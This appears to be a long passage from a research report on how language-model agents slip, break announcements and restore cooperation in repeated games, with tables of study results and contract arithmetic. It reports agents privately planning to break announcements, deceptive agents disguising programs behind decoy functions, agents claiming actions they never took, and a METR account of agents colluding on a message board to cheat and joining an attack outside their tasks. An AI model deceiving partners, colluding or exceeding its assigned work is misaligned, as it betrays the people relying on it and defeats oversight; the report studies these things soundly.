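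| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 60.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 61.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 48.1% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 45.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 22.2% | 30.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B broke the same share of announcements, but Claude's answers varied much less. Qwen3-30B broke the smallest share, yet its answers varied the most. The last column is an imperfect measure of the slip rate, since a model may vary its answer because two actions have equal payoffs, and three of the games offer six actions instead of two. Newer models are also available. Still, the results show that how often a model breaks its announcements is separate from how randomly it acts, and only the randomness belongs in the formulas as e.

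### Departures planned in advance

The assigned announcements leave open what agents do with promises of their own. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used the same six games but had groups of five agents play ten rounds and write their own announcements. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down which action it intended to take and what it would announce.
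2. The agents announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its real action.

After each round, the agents learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. A broken announcement counts as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement.

In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3 percent in the weakest-link game, where everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 percent in the weakest-link game to 61.9 percent in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost to spare the whole group a larger loss. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2 percent in a fishing game to 98.6 percent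 in a game about whether to go to a crowded bar. (The paper's summary gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent "for the same model", but this combines Claude's lowest figure with Llama's highest.)

In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, they had privately planned more than 90 percent of the breaches. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, which had planned only 4.5 percent. It mostly announced what it intended to do, then changed its action after hearing the others. Someone who could read an agent's private plans would therefore foresee nearly every breach in some games and almost none in others. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how a model arrives at its action. The prompts may also have encouraged planned breaches by asking for the intended action and the announcement separately and stressing that the final choice was private.

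The rates of deviation also changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 deviated almost every time at first, but only 1 percent of the time by the ninth round. In the volunteer's dilemma, its rate rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent. In all three cases, a rate measured in a single round would have been badly wrong for later rounds.

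Agents can also break their announcements and still cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4 percent of theirs by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, close to the 3 that a cooperating group can get. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2. When a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first did the same. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, which made them completely reliable although none of them cooperated. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5.

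Models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as though their announcements were binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents got 0.02 a round while the others got 2.62, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. Such a gap can arise without any execution errors, because Llama relied on the others' announcements and the others did not order the dish they had announced.

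These figures describe agents that are instructed to win and are under no obligation to keep their word. Shi and colleagues warn against using the figures as estimates of deception in deployed systems. An agent instructed to honour its announcements might keep to them much more often, but neither of the two experiments on announcements included that instruction.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

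An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. For example, a chatbot may offer to send a reminder tomorrow, but unless it has a tool for scheduling tasks, it won't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the way it runs could carry it out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, it may not be running at the promised time, or it may have promised that someone else will act when it has no way to arrange that. These limits depend on how the owner has set up the agent, so an empty promise is recognisable as soon as the agent makes it.

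Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, to four small open-weight models. They counted a response as a failure if the agent made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised to act but never called a suitable tool it had. When the agents had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9 percent of the small models' responses failed. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.4 percent of the time, though it also judged all the responses, including its own. It did better mainly by declining or asking questions. Every model still sometimes promised to use a tool it had and then didn't call it.

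Telling the small models what they could not do nearly halved their failures when they had no way to carry out the request, but made no difference when they had a scheduler and neglected to use it. Explicit instructions to call the tool or refuse removed most failures, but also made the models refuse many requests they could have fulfilled. In another approach, a program checked each reply and had faulty ones rewritten, which removed more failures than the instructions did and caused fewer needless refusals.

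The rates in this study don't measure how often one agent will fail another, because the promises were to human users, about half the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and the rates refer to all responses instead of only those that contained a promise. But the same problem can easily arise between agents that bargain with each other. An agent might agree to transfer money next week without access to the account, or to cooperate in a later round that takes place after its session has ended.

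An agent that lacks a tool it needs to cooperate defects every time, even if it sincerely promised to cooperate, and forgiving it achieves nothing. Suppose its partner is reliable and plays generous tit-for-tat, forgiving two-thirds of defections. In the standard example, the forgiving agent's payoff averages 1/3 per round. The defecting agent averages 3, as much as under full cooperation, so its owner has no reason to provide the missing tool.

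### What this does to a fixed, independent slip rate

The formulas in the earlier sections mostly use one slip rate for every situation. That assumption fits random variation between answers to the same prompt fairly well, but not misunderstood instructions, profitable breaches or missing tools. These occur nearly always in some situations and hardly ever in others, so an average slip rate can be misleading. Suppose an agent flips half its actions in one kind of situation, which makes up a tenth of cases, and never flips in the rest. Its average slip rate is 5 percent, far below the limit of 1/3 for deterring defection. But in that one kind of situation its responsiveness is zero, and a partner that recognises the situation does best to defect.

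Chosen breaches of a policy should become more common as the gain from defecting rises and less common as the fine rises, while the rate of slips, in the strict sense, doesn't depend on the payoffs. A tester could estimate how much each contributes to a measured rate by repeating the test with different fines and seeing which breaches disappear. This may not separate them cleanly, because Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of rounds in one version of the game and in 91 percent of rounds in another that differed only in its units. A test with small payoffs may poorly predict what the same agent will do with large ones.

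Slips in successive rounds may not be independent either. All five models that Han and colleagues tested followed their own previous move more closely than their partner's. If this means that a model tends to repeat its last move, one accidental defection could lead to several more even if the partner doesn't retaliate. But the pattern may partly reflect games in which an agent cooperated or defected throughout, so it is only weak evidence that one slip leads to another.

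The assumption that agents deviate from their policies independently is hardest to defend when the agents are copies of one model. The five answers that Shi and colleagues collected in each scenario are in effect answers from five copies in the same situation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agreement figures imply that two answers matched about 96 percent of the time. Two agents that each broke 56.6 percent of their announcements independently and at random would both keep their word or both break it only 51 percent of the time. In the ten-round games, all the Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma broke their announcements in the first round, and almost none did in the second. Copies of less consistent models match less often (about half of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed), and copies in different roles or with different histories may also behave less alike.

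Shared slips can help or harm cooperation, depending on the policy. The following table gives long-run cooperation rates for two players that use the same policy and each flip 10 percent of their actions, either independently or always in the same rounds.

| Policy | Independent slips | Shared slips |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most generous tit-for-tat | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.76 | 0.90 |
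| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Under both forms of tit-for-tat, each player responds only to the other's last move, so the average depends on how often each player slips, not on whether they slip in the same round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, two players that defect in the same round both return to cooperation in the next. Under contrite tit-for-tat, two players that slip together are both at fault, so neither retaliates.

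Larger groups can fail much more often when their members lapse together. Suppose a project succeeds if at least eight of its ten agents do their part, and each agent lapses 5 percent of the time. The project fails about 1 percent of the time if the lapses are independent, but 5 percent of the time if all ten agents are copies that lapse together. Agents that can communicate may also depart from their instructions together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that used a message board to collaborate on ways of cheating and joined an attack on the company Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

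Shared errors help a program that simulates its partner, because the simulation will tend to go wrong in the same situations as the real run. They are a problem when the monitor enforcing a contract is a copy of the agent. The calculation of the minimum fine assumed that the monitor misreads every action with the same probability, but a monitor that misunderstands the contract in the same way as the agent will approve the breaches that result. No fine can deter these breaches, because the monitor never reports them.

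## Experiments on language-model agents that cooperate conditionally

Researchers can study the effect of slips at an exactly known rate by having software flip some of the agents' actions. They usually set the rate at 10 percent, which is within the range of 7 to 21 percent that Han and colleagues inferred from play. But the software flips every action with the same probability, whereas a language model's own errors tend to cluster in certain situations.

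### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write complete strategies in plain English instead of choosing an action each round. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into Python programs, which played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in matches of 1,000 rounds. Some matches had no slips, and in others the software flipped each action with probability 0.1. Each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore scored 2 points more than cooperating, compared with 1 in the standard example.

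Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The direct prompt explained the game. The self-criticism prompt also had the model find faults in its strategy and rewrite it. The real-world prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation without using game-theory terms. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat. The table gives the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies played each other.

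| Model | Prompt | No slips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | Self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | Real-world | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Real-world | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With these payoffs and flips, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in the long run. Generous players can do better, but they have to be less generous than in the standard example. A player whose partner cooperates 90 percent of the time gains 1.9 by defecting, then loses 3.1 times the partner's responsiveness in the next round. To deter defection, the partner's responsiveness must be at least 0.61, which allows a generosity of up to about 0.23. Two players with that generosity average 2.67.

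GPT-4o's cooperative strategies came close to this figure. Under the real-world prompt they slightly exceeded it, which may mean that they forgave a little too much, but aggressive strategies still earned less against them (2.53) than another cooperative strategy did (2.74). Claude's strategies under the first two prompts did worse than tit-for-tat, so they probably retaliated more than tit-for-tat does. Many of them compared the two players' running totals, and a player that keeps defecting until it has caught up can prolong mutual retaliation. Claude did much better under the real-world prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was then more likely to treat a partner's defection as a possible accident.

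The results cover slips in actions but not in program texts, because the researchers repaired or replaced faulty programs before play began.

Willis and colleagues also simulated which strategies would spread in a population of 12 players. After everyone had played everyone else, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, replaced a random player. This continued until all 12 were aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral. They ran 100 simulations per condition, each starting with equal numbers of the three types. Flips made an all-aggressive outcome more common for both models and all three prompts.

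Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models from three companies and 500 simulations per condition. (The paper's conclusion gives a total of 4,800 simulations, but its 48 conditions would make 24,000.) This time each company's own model wrote the programs, so differences between companies partly reflect coding ability. Without slips, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies did in the other two. The next table shows averages over the three prompts, again for populations that started with equal numbers. The figures for the two older models come from Willis and colleagues.

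| Model | All aggressive, no slips | All aggressive, 10% flips | Fall in all-cooperative outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 13 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 8 points |

Zúñiga Bolívar uses the last column to measure sensitivity to slips, and finds that the newer Claude model may do better than the older one, though the difference is not statistically significant. This measure counts a switch from cooperative to neutral strategies as harm, although the two types behaved almost alike. Takeovers by aggressive strategies are more informative. They rose by 17 points for the newer Claude model and 12 for the older one, a difference that is also too small to be reliable, so there is no sign that newer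 models cope better with slips.

Flips seem mainly to weaken selection against aggression, and they did not make it profitable in general. A type that earns the same as the others takes over about a third of the time, matching its starting share. Aggressive strategies took over much less often than that without flips, and flips mostly brought them closer to a third. In the original experiment, they still earned no more than the other types when actions could flip, but the gap in earnings was smaller. Willis and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a partner cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident and so has less cause to retaliate.

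The starting population affected the results more than the choice of model did. When eight of the 12 players began as aggressive, between 52 and 77 percent of Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations with flips ended all-aggressive, as did between 12 and 65 percent of those without flips. The paper's tables give payoffs only for games without slips, so they do not show whether the newer models' strategies forgive at a better rate.

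### Agents that can explain a defection

Agents with strategies fixed in advance cannot discuss what went wrong. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents chose an action each round, and some could exchange messages. All ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. They played 30 rounds with the same payoffs as in the previous experiments, and the software again flipped each action with probability 0.1. The prompt included a warning that players might occasionally take an unintended action, but not how often.

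Neutral agents were told only to maximise their own payoff. Benevolent agents were also told not to deceive or exploit the other player, while deceptive agents were told to mislead it. In games with messages, each agent chose its action and then wrote one sentence, which the other agent saw before the next round. The researchers ran 15 games for each pairing of agent types, both with and without messages.

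In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated in different rounds, as tit-for-tat players do after one defects by mistake, and both defected from round 20 until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and they did so in round 18.

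Overall, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent with them. If these are rates of intended actions, messages brought the agents very close to the highest generosity that still deters patient players from defecting, about 23 percent. If they are rates of executed actions, flips alone would produce a rate of 10 percent, so the agents intended to forgive about 0 percent of the time without messages and 15 percent with them. Either way, agents without messages forgave much too rarely.

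Messages did not produce high payoffs. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' payoff matrix, which seems to describe games with messages, two neutral agents averaged 2.33 per round. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.37 over 30 rounds with the same flips. Two benevolent agents averaged only 1.90, and benevolent agents intended to cooperate just 33 percent of the time even with messages.

However, the agents may have had a good reason to defect. The prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round after each one, although every game lasted 30 rounds. At that chance, and with 10 percent of actions flipped, an agent facing tit-for-tat gains 1.9 by defecting and can expect to lose only about 1.7 to retaliation. The experiment therefore does not show how forgiving the agents would be if they expected a long game.

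Messages helped only if they were honest. Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, a far lower rate than the agents that Shi and colleagues tested, but they wrote each message after choosing their action. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises. In the two-player game, these broken promises mostly led to mutual defection. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, messages raised a lone deceptive agent's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while the three benevolent agents' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not exclude only the deceptive agent from the benefits of their work.

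Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tried to distinguish deliberate defections from accidental ones. Among 1,261 rounds in which deceptive agents promised to cooperate, 25 ended in defection only because the software had flipped the action. A classifier that used the model's internal activity separated these 25 perfectly from the deliberate defections, while one that used the text of the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance. But the software flipped the action after the agent had decided, so the classifier only had to detect the decision. Detecting a slip that the model makes while deciding could be much harder.

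### Apologies and compensation

In *From Apology to Action*, two copies of a model received prompts describing what each had just done in a round that neither had played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The study used four models and three sets of payoffs, stated as penalties in the prompts, and recorded 8,640 encounters. In 480 of these, an agent that apologised could also take over part of the other's penalty as compensation.

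The case in which a single agent had defected is the most like a slip, although the prompt did not call the defection an accident. In the next table, the first two percentage columns show how often each side cooperated after the defector apologised in the main experiment, where compensation was not possible. The remaining columns come from the smaller experiment.

| Model | Defector cooperates | Victim cooperates | Defectors that compensated | Defector cooperates after compensating | Victim cooperates after compensation |
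|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

The victim's rate of cooperation directly measures its generosity after an apology. Under the usual formula, the maximum generosity is 2/3 for the first set of payoffs and 3/4 for the second. For the third it is zero, because a defection gains 5 and one round of retaliation takes away only 5. Claude's rate of 76 percent is above all three limits, so a deliberate defector could profit by apologising to it after every defection. Gemini's rate is close to the average of the limits, and Mistral's is well below it. These rates combine all three sets of payoffs, so they do not show whether the models forgave less when forgiveness was more dangerous.

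In theory, compensation deters deliberate defection only if it exceeds what the defector gained. That gain was 2 points for the first two sets of payoffs and 5 for the third. The average transfer after a one-sided defection ranged from 3.5 points for Mistral to 5 for Gemini. Although these amounts were similar, GPT-5.5 and Gemini always returned to mutual cooperation after compensation, while the two Mistral agents did so in one case out of 30.

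This does not show that compensation caused the cooperation, since the agents chose whether to pay. GPT-5.5 paid in all but one case, leaving only one unpaid case for comparison. Gemini's results hint more strongly at an effect, because its victims often defected after an apology without compensation, but it paid only eight times. The transfers also changed only the penalties displayed to the agents, and the encounter ended after one more choice.

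Some agents made slips of their own. The prompts labelled defection Option A and cooperation Option B. In one exchange, two Claude agents apologised and proposed to cooperate by both choosing Option A, which they then did. They kept their agreement, but both choices were recorded as defections after a promise to cooperate.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, forced both the defection and the apology. Two agents running on Gemini Pro acted as firms that each chose how much to produce, with higher output lowering the price for both. In the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 5 units and earns 25 per round. If both produce only 3.75 units, each earns 28.1, and the agents reached that level by round 5. The experimenters then did the following:

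1. They forced one firm to produce 5.625 units, the most profitable response to an output of 3.75. The other retaliated by producing 5.
2. They forced the first firm to cut its output to 2.5 units as an apology. The other went back to 3.75.

Against an output of 3.75, a firm gains 3.5 from this defection and loses 6.3 by apologising, so the apology is large enough to deter it from doing both. However, Yao and colleagues do not report how many times they ran the test or what happened without an apology, so the other firm might have resumed cooperation anyway. The cooperative prompt they print for a related game instructs agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. If the two firms had similar instructions, their behaviour may show only that the model can follow a conditional policy.

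Cooperation failed in groups of more than two agents when they saw only the total of everyone's actions. Their behaviour became erratic, although the total was all they needed to calculate the price. A total does not show which agent deviated, so agents cannot direct retaliation or forgiveness at the right one.

### Programs written for others to read

Agents that can read each other's policies may not need apologies, but they have to understand those policies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether twelve models could predict if each of 239 programs from the Axelrod library would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and still 84 percent when the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that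 make random choices, which is a problem if a program's text includes its own slip rate.

Suppose two agents each misjudge the other's program 12 percent of the time, whether or not it is cooperative. Their responsiveness is then 0.76, which is more than enough to deter defection in the standard example, but at least one of them mistakes the other for a defector in about 23 percent of encounters. The test cannot confirm these figures because it does not separate the two kinds of error. It also puts tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in the same category, so a model can score well without recognising whether a program punishes defection. Newer models may read code more accurately.

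In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both sides of a repeated program game. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. In each stage, the programs played a ten-round game and could read each other's current source code. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where this helped.

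In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage. They examined the opponent's code most in the first stage, while later programs used variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves instead. Cooperative agents mainly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit it most often, and they made almost all the attempts to disguise a program. Exploitation was only moderately successful, and deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

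The results were less favourable to cooperation in a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents instructed only to maximise their score took over the population. The programs also became more complicated over time, which created more opportunities for mistakes.

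One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to search one move ahead and hide the search behind a decoy function and misleading comments. Kimi K2 then wrote a program that performs the search but contains no decoy or comments. The program also appears to confuse the two players' coins when it predicts the opponent's next move. An opponent reading this code would have seen the real method, but would have been wrong to assume it worked as planned.

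Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had DeepSeek-V3 write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not only identical ones. The model wrote ten pairs independently, and each pair played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, whereas independently written programs that required identical text would almost never have cooperated.

After a round of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated in 305 of 306 moves. In the other 94 moves, which were first moves or followed a round with at least one defection, they cooperated only 37 times. This suggests that the programs were much better at maintaining cooperation than at restoring it. The prompt recommended tit-for-tat as a fallback when the comparison was inconclusive, but the software added no slips that would have tested this fallback.

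### Rewriting a policy in response to another

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* moves the reading to an earlier stage. The finished programs do not examine each other during play. Instead, a language model reads one agent's program and writes the other agent's program as a response to it. The method works as follows:

1. One program stays fixed, and o4-mini writes a response to its code.
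2. Software tests whether the response runs and how well it scores against the fixed program.
3. The test results become written feedback, which guides a revision of the response.
4. After several revisions the roles switch, and the process continues.

At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined score. Because the programs are fixed by then, an owner who secretly substituted a defecting program would face no punishment during play. The method can find good pairs of policies, but it does not enforce an agreement between owners with conflicting interests.

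The experiments avoided this problem by using games in which both agents want the same outcome. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly found the best pair of actions. Results were unstable in a more complicated task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best possible score, but average performance fell in the later steps. At some steps the model produced code that did not run.

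Slips can matter even in games without a conflict of interest. In one of the coordination games, both agents get 11 if they both choose the first of three actions, but lose 30 if one of them chooses the second instead. If each agent slips 5 percent of the time, to one of the two unintended actions at random, both aiming for the first action gives them only 8.5 each on average. Above a slip rate of one in six, they do better by both aiming for the third action, which gives 5 but carries little risk. The programs played without slips, so the experiment does not test whether a language model would account for this.

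### Slips when the policies are visible

Neither study of readable programs tested whether making policies visible prevents retaliation after a slip. In theory, it does if the programs respond only to each other's code. Kimi K2's programs increasingly responded to past moves instead. Two tit-for-tat programs, for example, would retaliate after a slip even if each could read the other's code.

Visible code could still help such programs end a feud. A player that can see its partner uses tit-for-tat can work out that it should respond to its own accidental defection as a contrite player would. But the code would not show whether the partner's last defection was an accident, unless it recorded the intended action as well as the executed one.

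No published experiment appears to have raised the slip rate step by step while letting the agents read each other's policies. Such an experiment could compare the same agents with visible and hidden policies. The table gives the theoretical payoffs for the standard example in a long game with flips in the final action.

| Slip rate | Programs that respond only to text | Most generous tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
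|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.90 | 2.85 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.40 | 2.10 | 2 |

If agents with hidden policies already forgave at the best rate, making the policies visible would add only 0.01 per round at a slip rate of 1 percent, and researchers would need thousands of rounds to detect the gain. The gain would be much larger for agents that retaliate like tit-for-tat, such as the neutral Gemma agents. An experiment that used only a 10 percent flip rate would miss any sudden collapse at a lower rate, which the theory predicts for programs that require near-certainty of cooperation.

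Varying what the agents know about the slips would also help. People in the Harvard experiment knew the exact error rate and became more lenient, while the Gemma agents had only a vague warning. None of the language-model studies compared agents that knew the rate with agents that did not. CoopEval, which tested contracts and mediators, included no slips. To find out whether apologies and compensation restore cooperation, experimenters would have to assign them at random instead of letting the agents choose.

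## Setting terms for agents that slip

Suppose two firms buy computing capacity from the same overloaded provider, and each leaves the ordering to an AI agent. Every hour, each agent can either hold back, ordering no more than an agreed quota, or grab whatever is available. As in the standard example, holding back is worth 3 to the other firm, and grabbing is worth 1 to the agent's own firm.

The table shows how often each agent holds back in the long run if both flip their actions at the same rate. "None" means both agents intend to grab every time and hold back only by accident.

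| Slip rate | Code check, slips only in the final action | Most generous tit-for-tat | Plain tit-for-tat | Strict proof that counts slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | None | None | None |

The choice of arrangement matters more than a moderate gain in reliability. At a slip rate of 5 percent, replacing plain tit-for-tat with the most generous version raises cooperation from 50 to 92.5 percent, while making plain tit-for-tat agents five times as reliable leaves cooperation at 50 percent. A code check adds only another 2.5 points, and it requires each firm to show the other its program and prove that it runs that program. Many firms will reasonably settle for generous tit-for-tat, but the right amount of generosity depends on the slip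 rate, so they have to estimate that rate.

### Estimating the slip rate

Suppose one firm says its agent slips 5 percent of the time, but the agent actually grabs 10 percent of the time. If the other firm accepts a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest agent, it needs about 150 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. This number depends heavily on the gap between the claimed and actual rates.

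| Claimed rate | Actual rate | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 20 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 5% | 6% | about 3,100 |

150 rounds take six days with hourly orders and almost three years with weekly orders, by which time the firms would probably have renegotiated. Over those rounds, the cheat's 7.5 extra grabs raise its owner's total payoff by 7.5 and lower the other firm's by 22.5.

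The formula is slightly optimistic because the cutoff must be a whole number of grabs. If the firm objects at 13 or more grabs in 150 rounds, it wrongly accuses an honest agent 4 percent of the time and misses the cheat 25 percent of the time. A cutoff of 15 reduces false accusations to less than 1 percent, but the firm then misses the cheat 46 percent of the time.

These numbers are also correct only if every round is an independent test, which is often false for language models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. The attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if they had been independent. If 150 test rounds consist of 15 situations repeated ten times each, and the correlation between repeats is 0.5, they provide only about as much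 information as 27 independent rounds. A firm would therefore learn more by testing 150 different situations once each.

These tests should also pair the two agents with each other, as Shi and colleagues recommend for any system that combines models from different providers.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, and demand more of agents that act without human review. They note that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone. The firms' bargain tolerates slips better, since each firm still gets 2.7 of a possible 3 with a slip rate of 10 percent and the most generous tit-for-tat. An agent that could place a ruinous order would need a much stricter standard.

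### What an allowance invites

If the contract allowed grabs in at most 5 percent of rounds, an honest agent with that slip rate would exceed the limit in nearly half of all 150-round periods. The limit therefore has to be higher. At 14 grabs per period, or 9.3 percent of rounds, the honest agent would exceed it less than once in a hundred periods.

The honest agent uses about 7.5 of those 14 grabs. An owner that wants to cheat can have its agent count its accidental grabs and use up the rest of the allowance on purpose just before the period ends. That allows an average of 6.5 deliberate grabs, which raise the owner's payoff by 6.5 and lower the other firm's by 19.5. A statistical test of whether the agent stayed within the limit can't detect this, because the agent never exceeds the limit. Ending periods at random times makes this harder, since the agent no longer knows when it is safe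 to use the remaining grabs.

A better solution is to charge for every grab, including those within the limit. As calculated earlier, a fee of 1 removes the gain from deliberate grabs and a fee of 3 fully compensates the other firm. The limit then only determines when the firms suspend the contract.

### Raising reliability by repetition

An owner can also run its agent several times and take the majority decision. If each run is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three runs are right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2 percent. Under the most generous tit-for-tat, two agents with this reliability hold back about 96 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent with single runs.

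Shared errors reduce the gain from majority voting. If half of each run's errors have a cause that affects all three runs, all three fail together 5 percent of the time. No voting procedure can correct those failures, and the majority is right only 94.2 percent of the time.

Real gains can be even smaller. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions that required them to search for and combine facts, with ten runs per question. A majority vote over three runs raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.6 to only 80.1 percent, whereas it would have reached about 89 percent if the runs had been independent. Gains for the four models ranged from 0.1 to 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, which commit an agent to a wrong path and which it often repeats in other runs.

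Using different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote of all the models was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

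In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard warnings from saved web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each. On chemicals with more than one warning, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70. Voting protected against the weaker models' errors but did not improve on the best model, though nine chemicals are too few to settle the comparison. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting procedure itself failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

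Repetition works better if the owner treats disagreement between runs as a reason for caution. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87 or 88 percent for three of the models, but they answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. A purchasing agent can't leave an order undecided, but it can choose the more cautious option when its runs disagree.

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, run the model three times each round, and grab only if all three runs choose to. If each run independently errs 10 percent of the time, an agent grabs by mistake once in 1,000 rounds. It retaliates after only 73 percent of the other's grabs, which is still more than enough to deter deliberate ones. Cooperation settles at 99.6 percent, compared with 50 percent if the agents used a majority vote. If half the errors affect all three runs, cooperation falls to 79 percent, though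 more forgiveness could raise it to about 92. Requiring all three runs to agree helps because it makes mistaken grabs rarer than mistaken forgiveness, and a majority vote does not.

### Long tasks

An order may involve many steps, such as reading the usage meter, checking what the other agent did, calculating the quota and sending the request. If every step has to succeed and each independently does so 99 percent of the time, a 50-step order succeeds 61 percent of the time and a 69-step order slightly less than half the time. For a 50-step order to slip only 5 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

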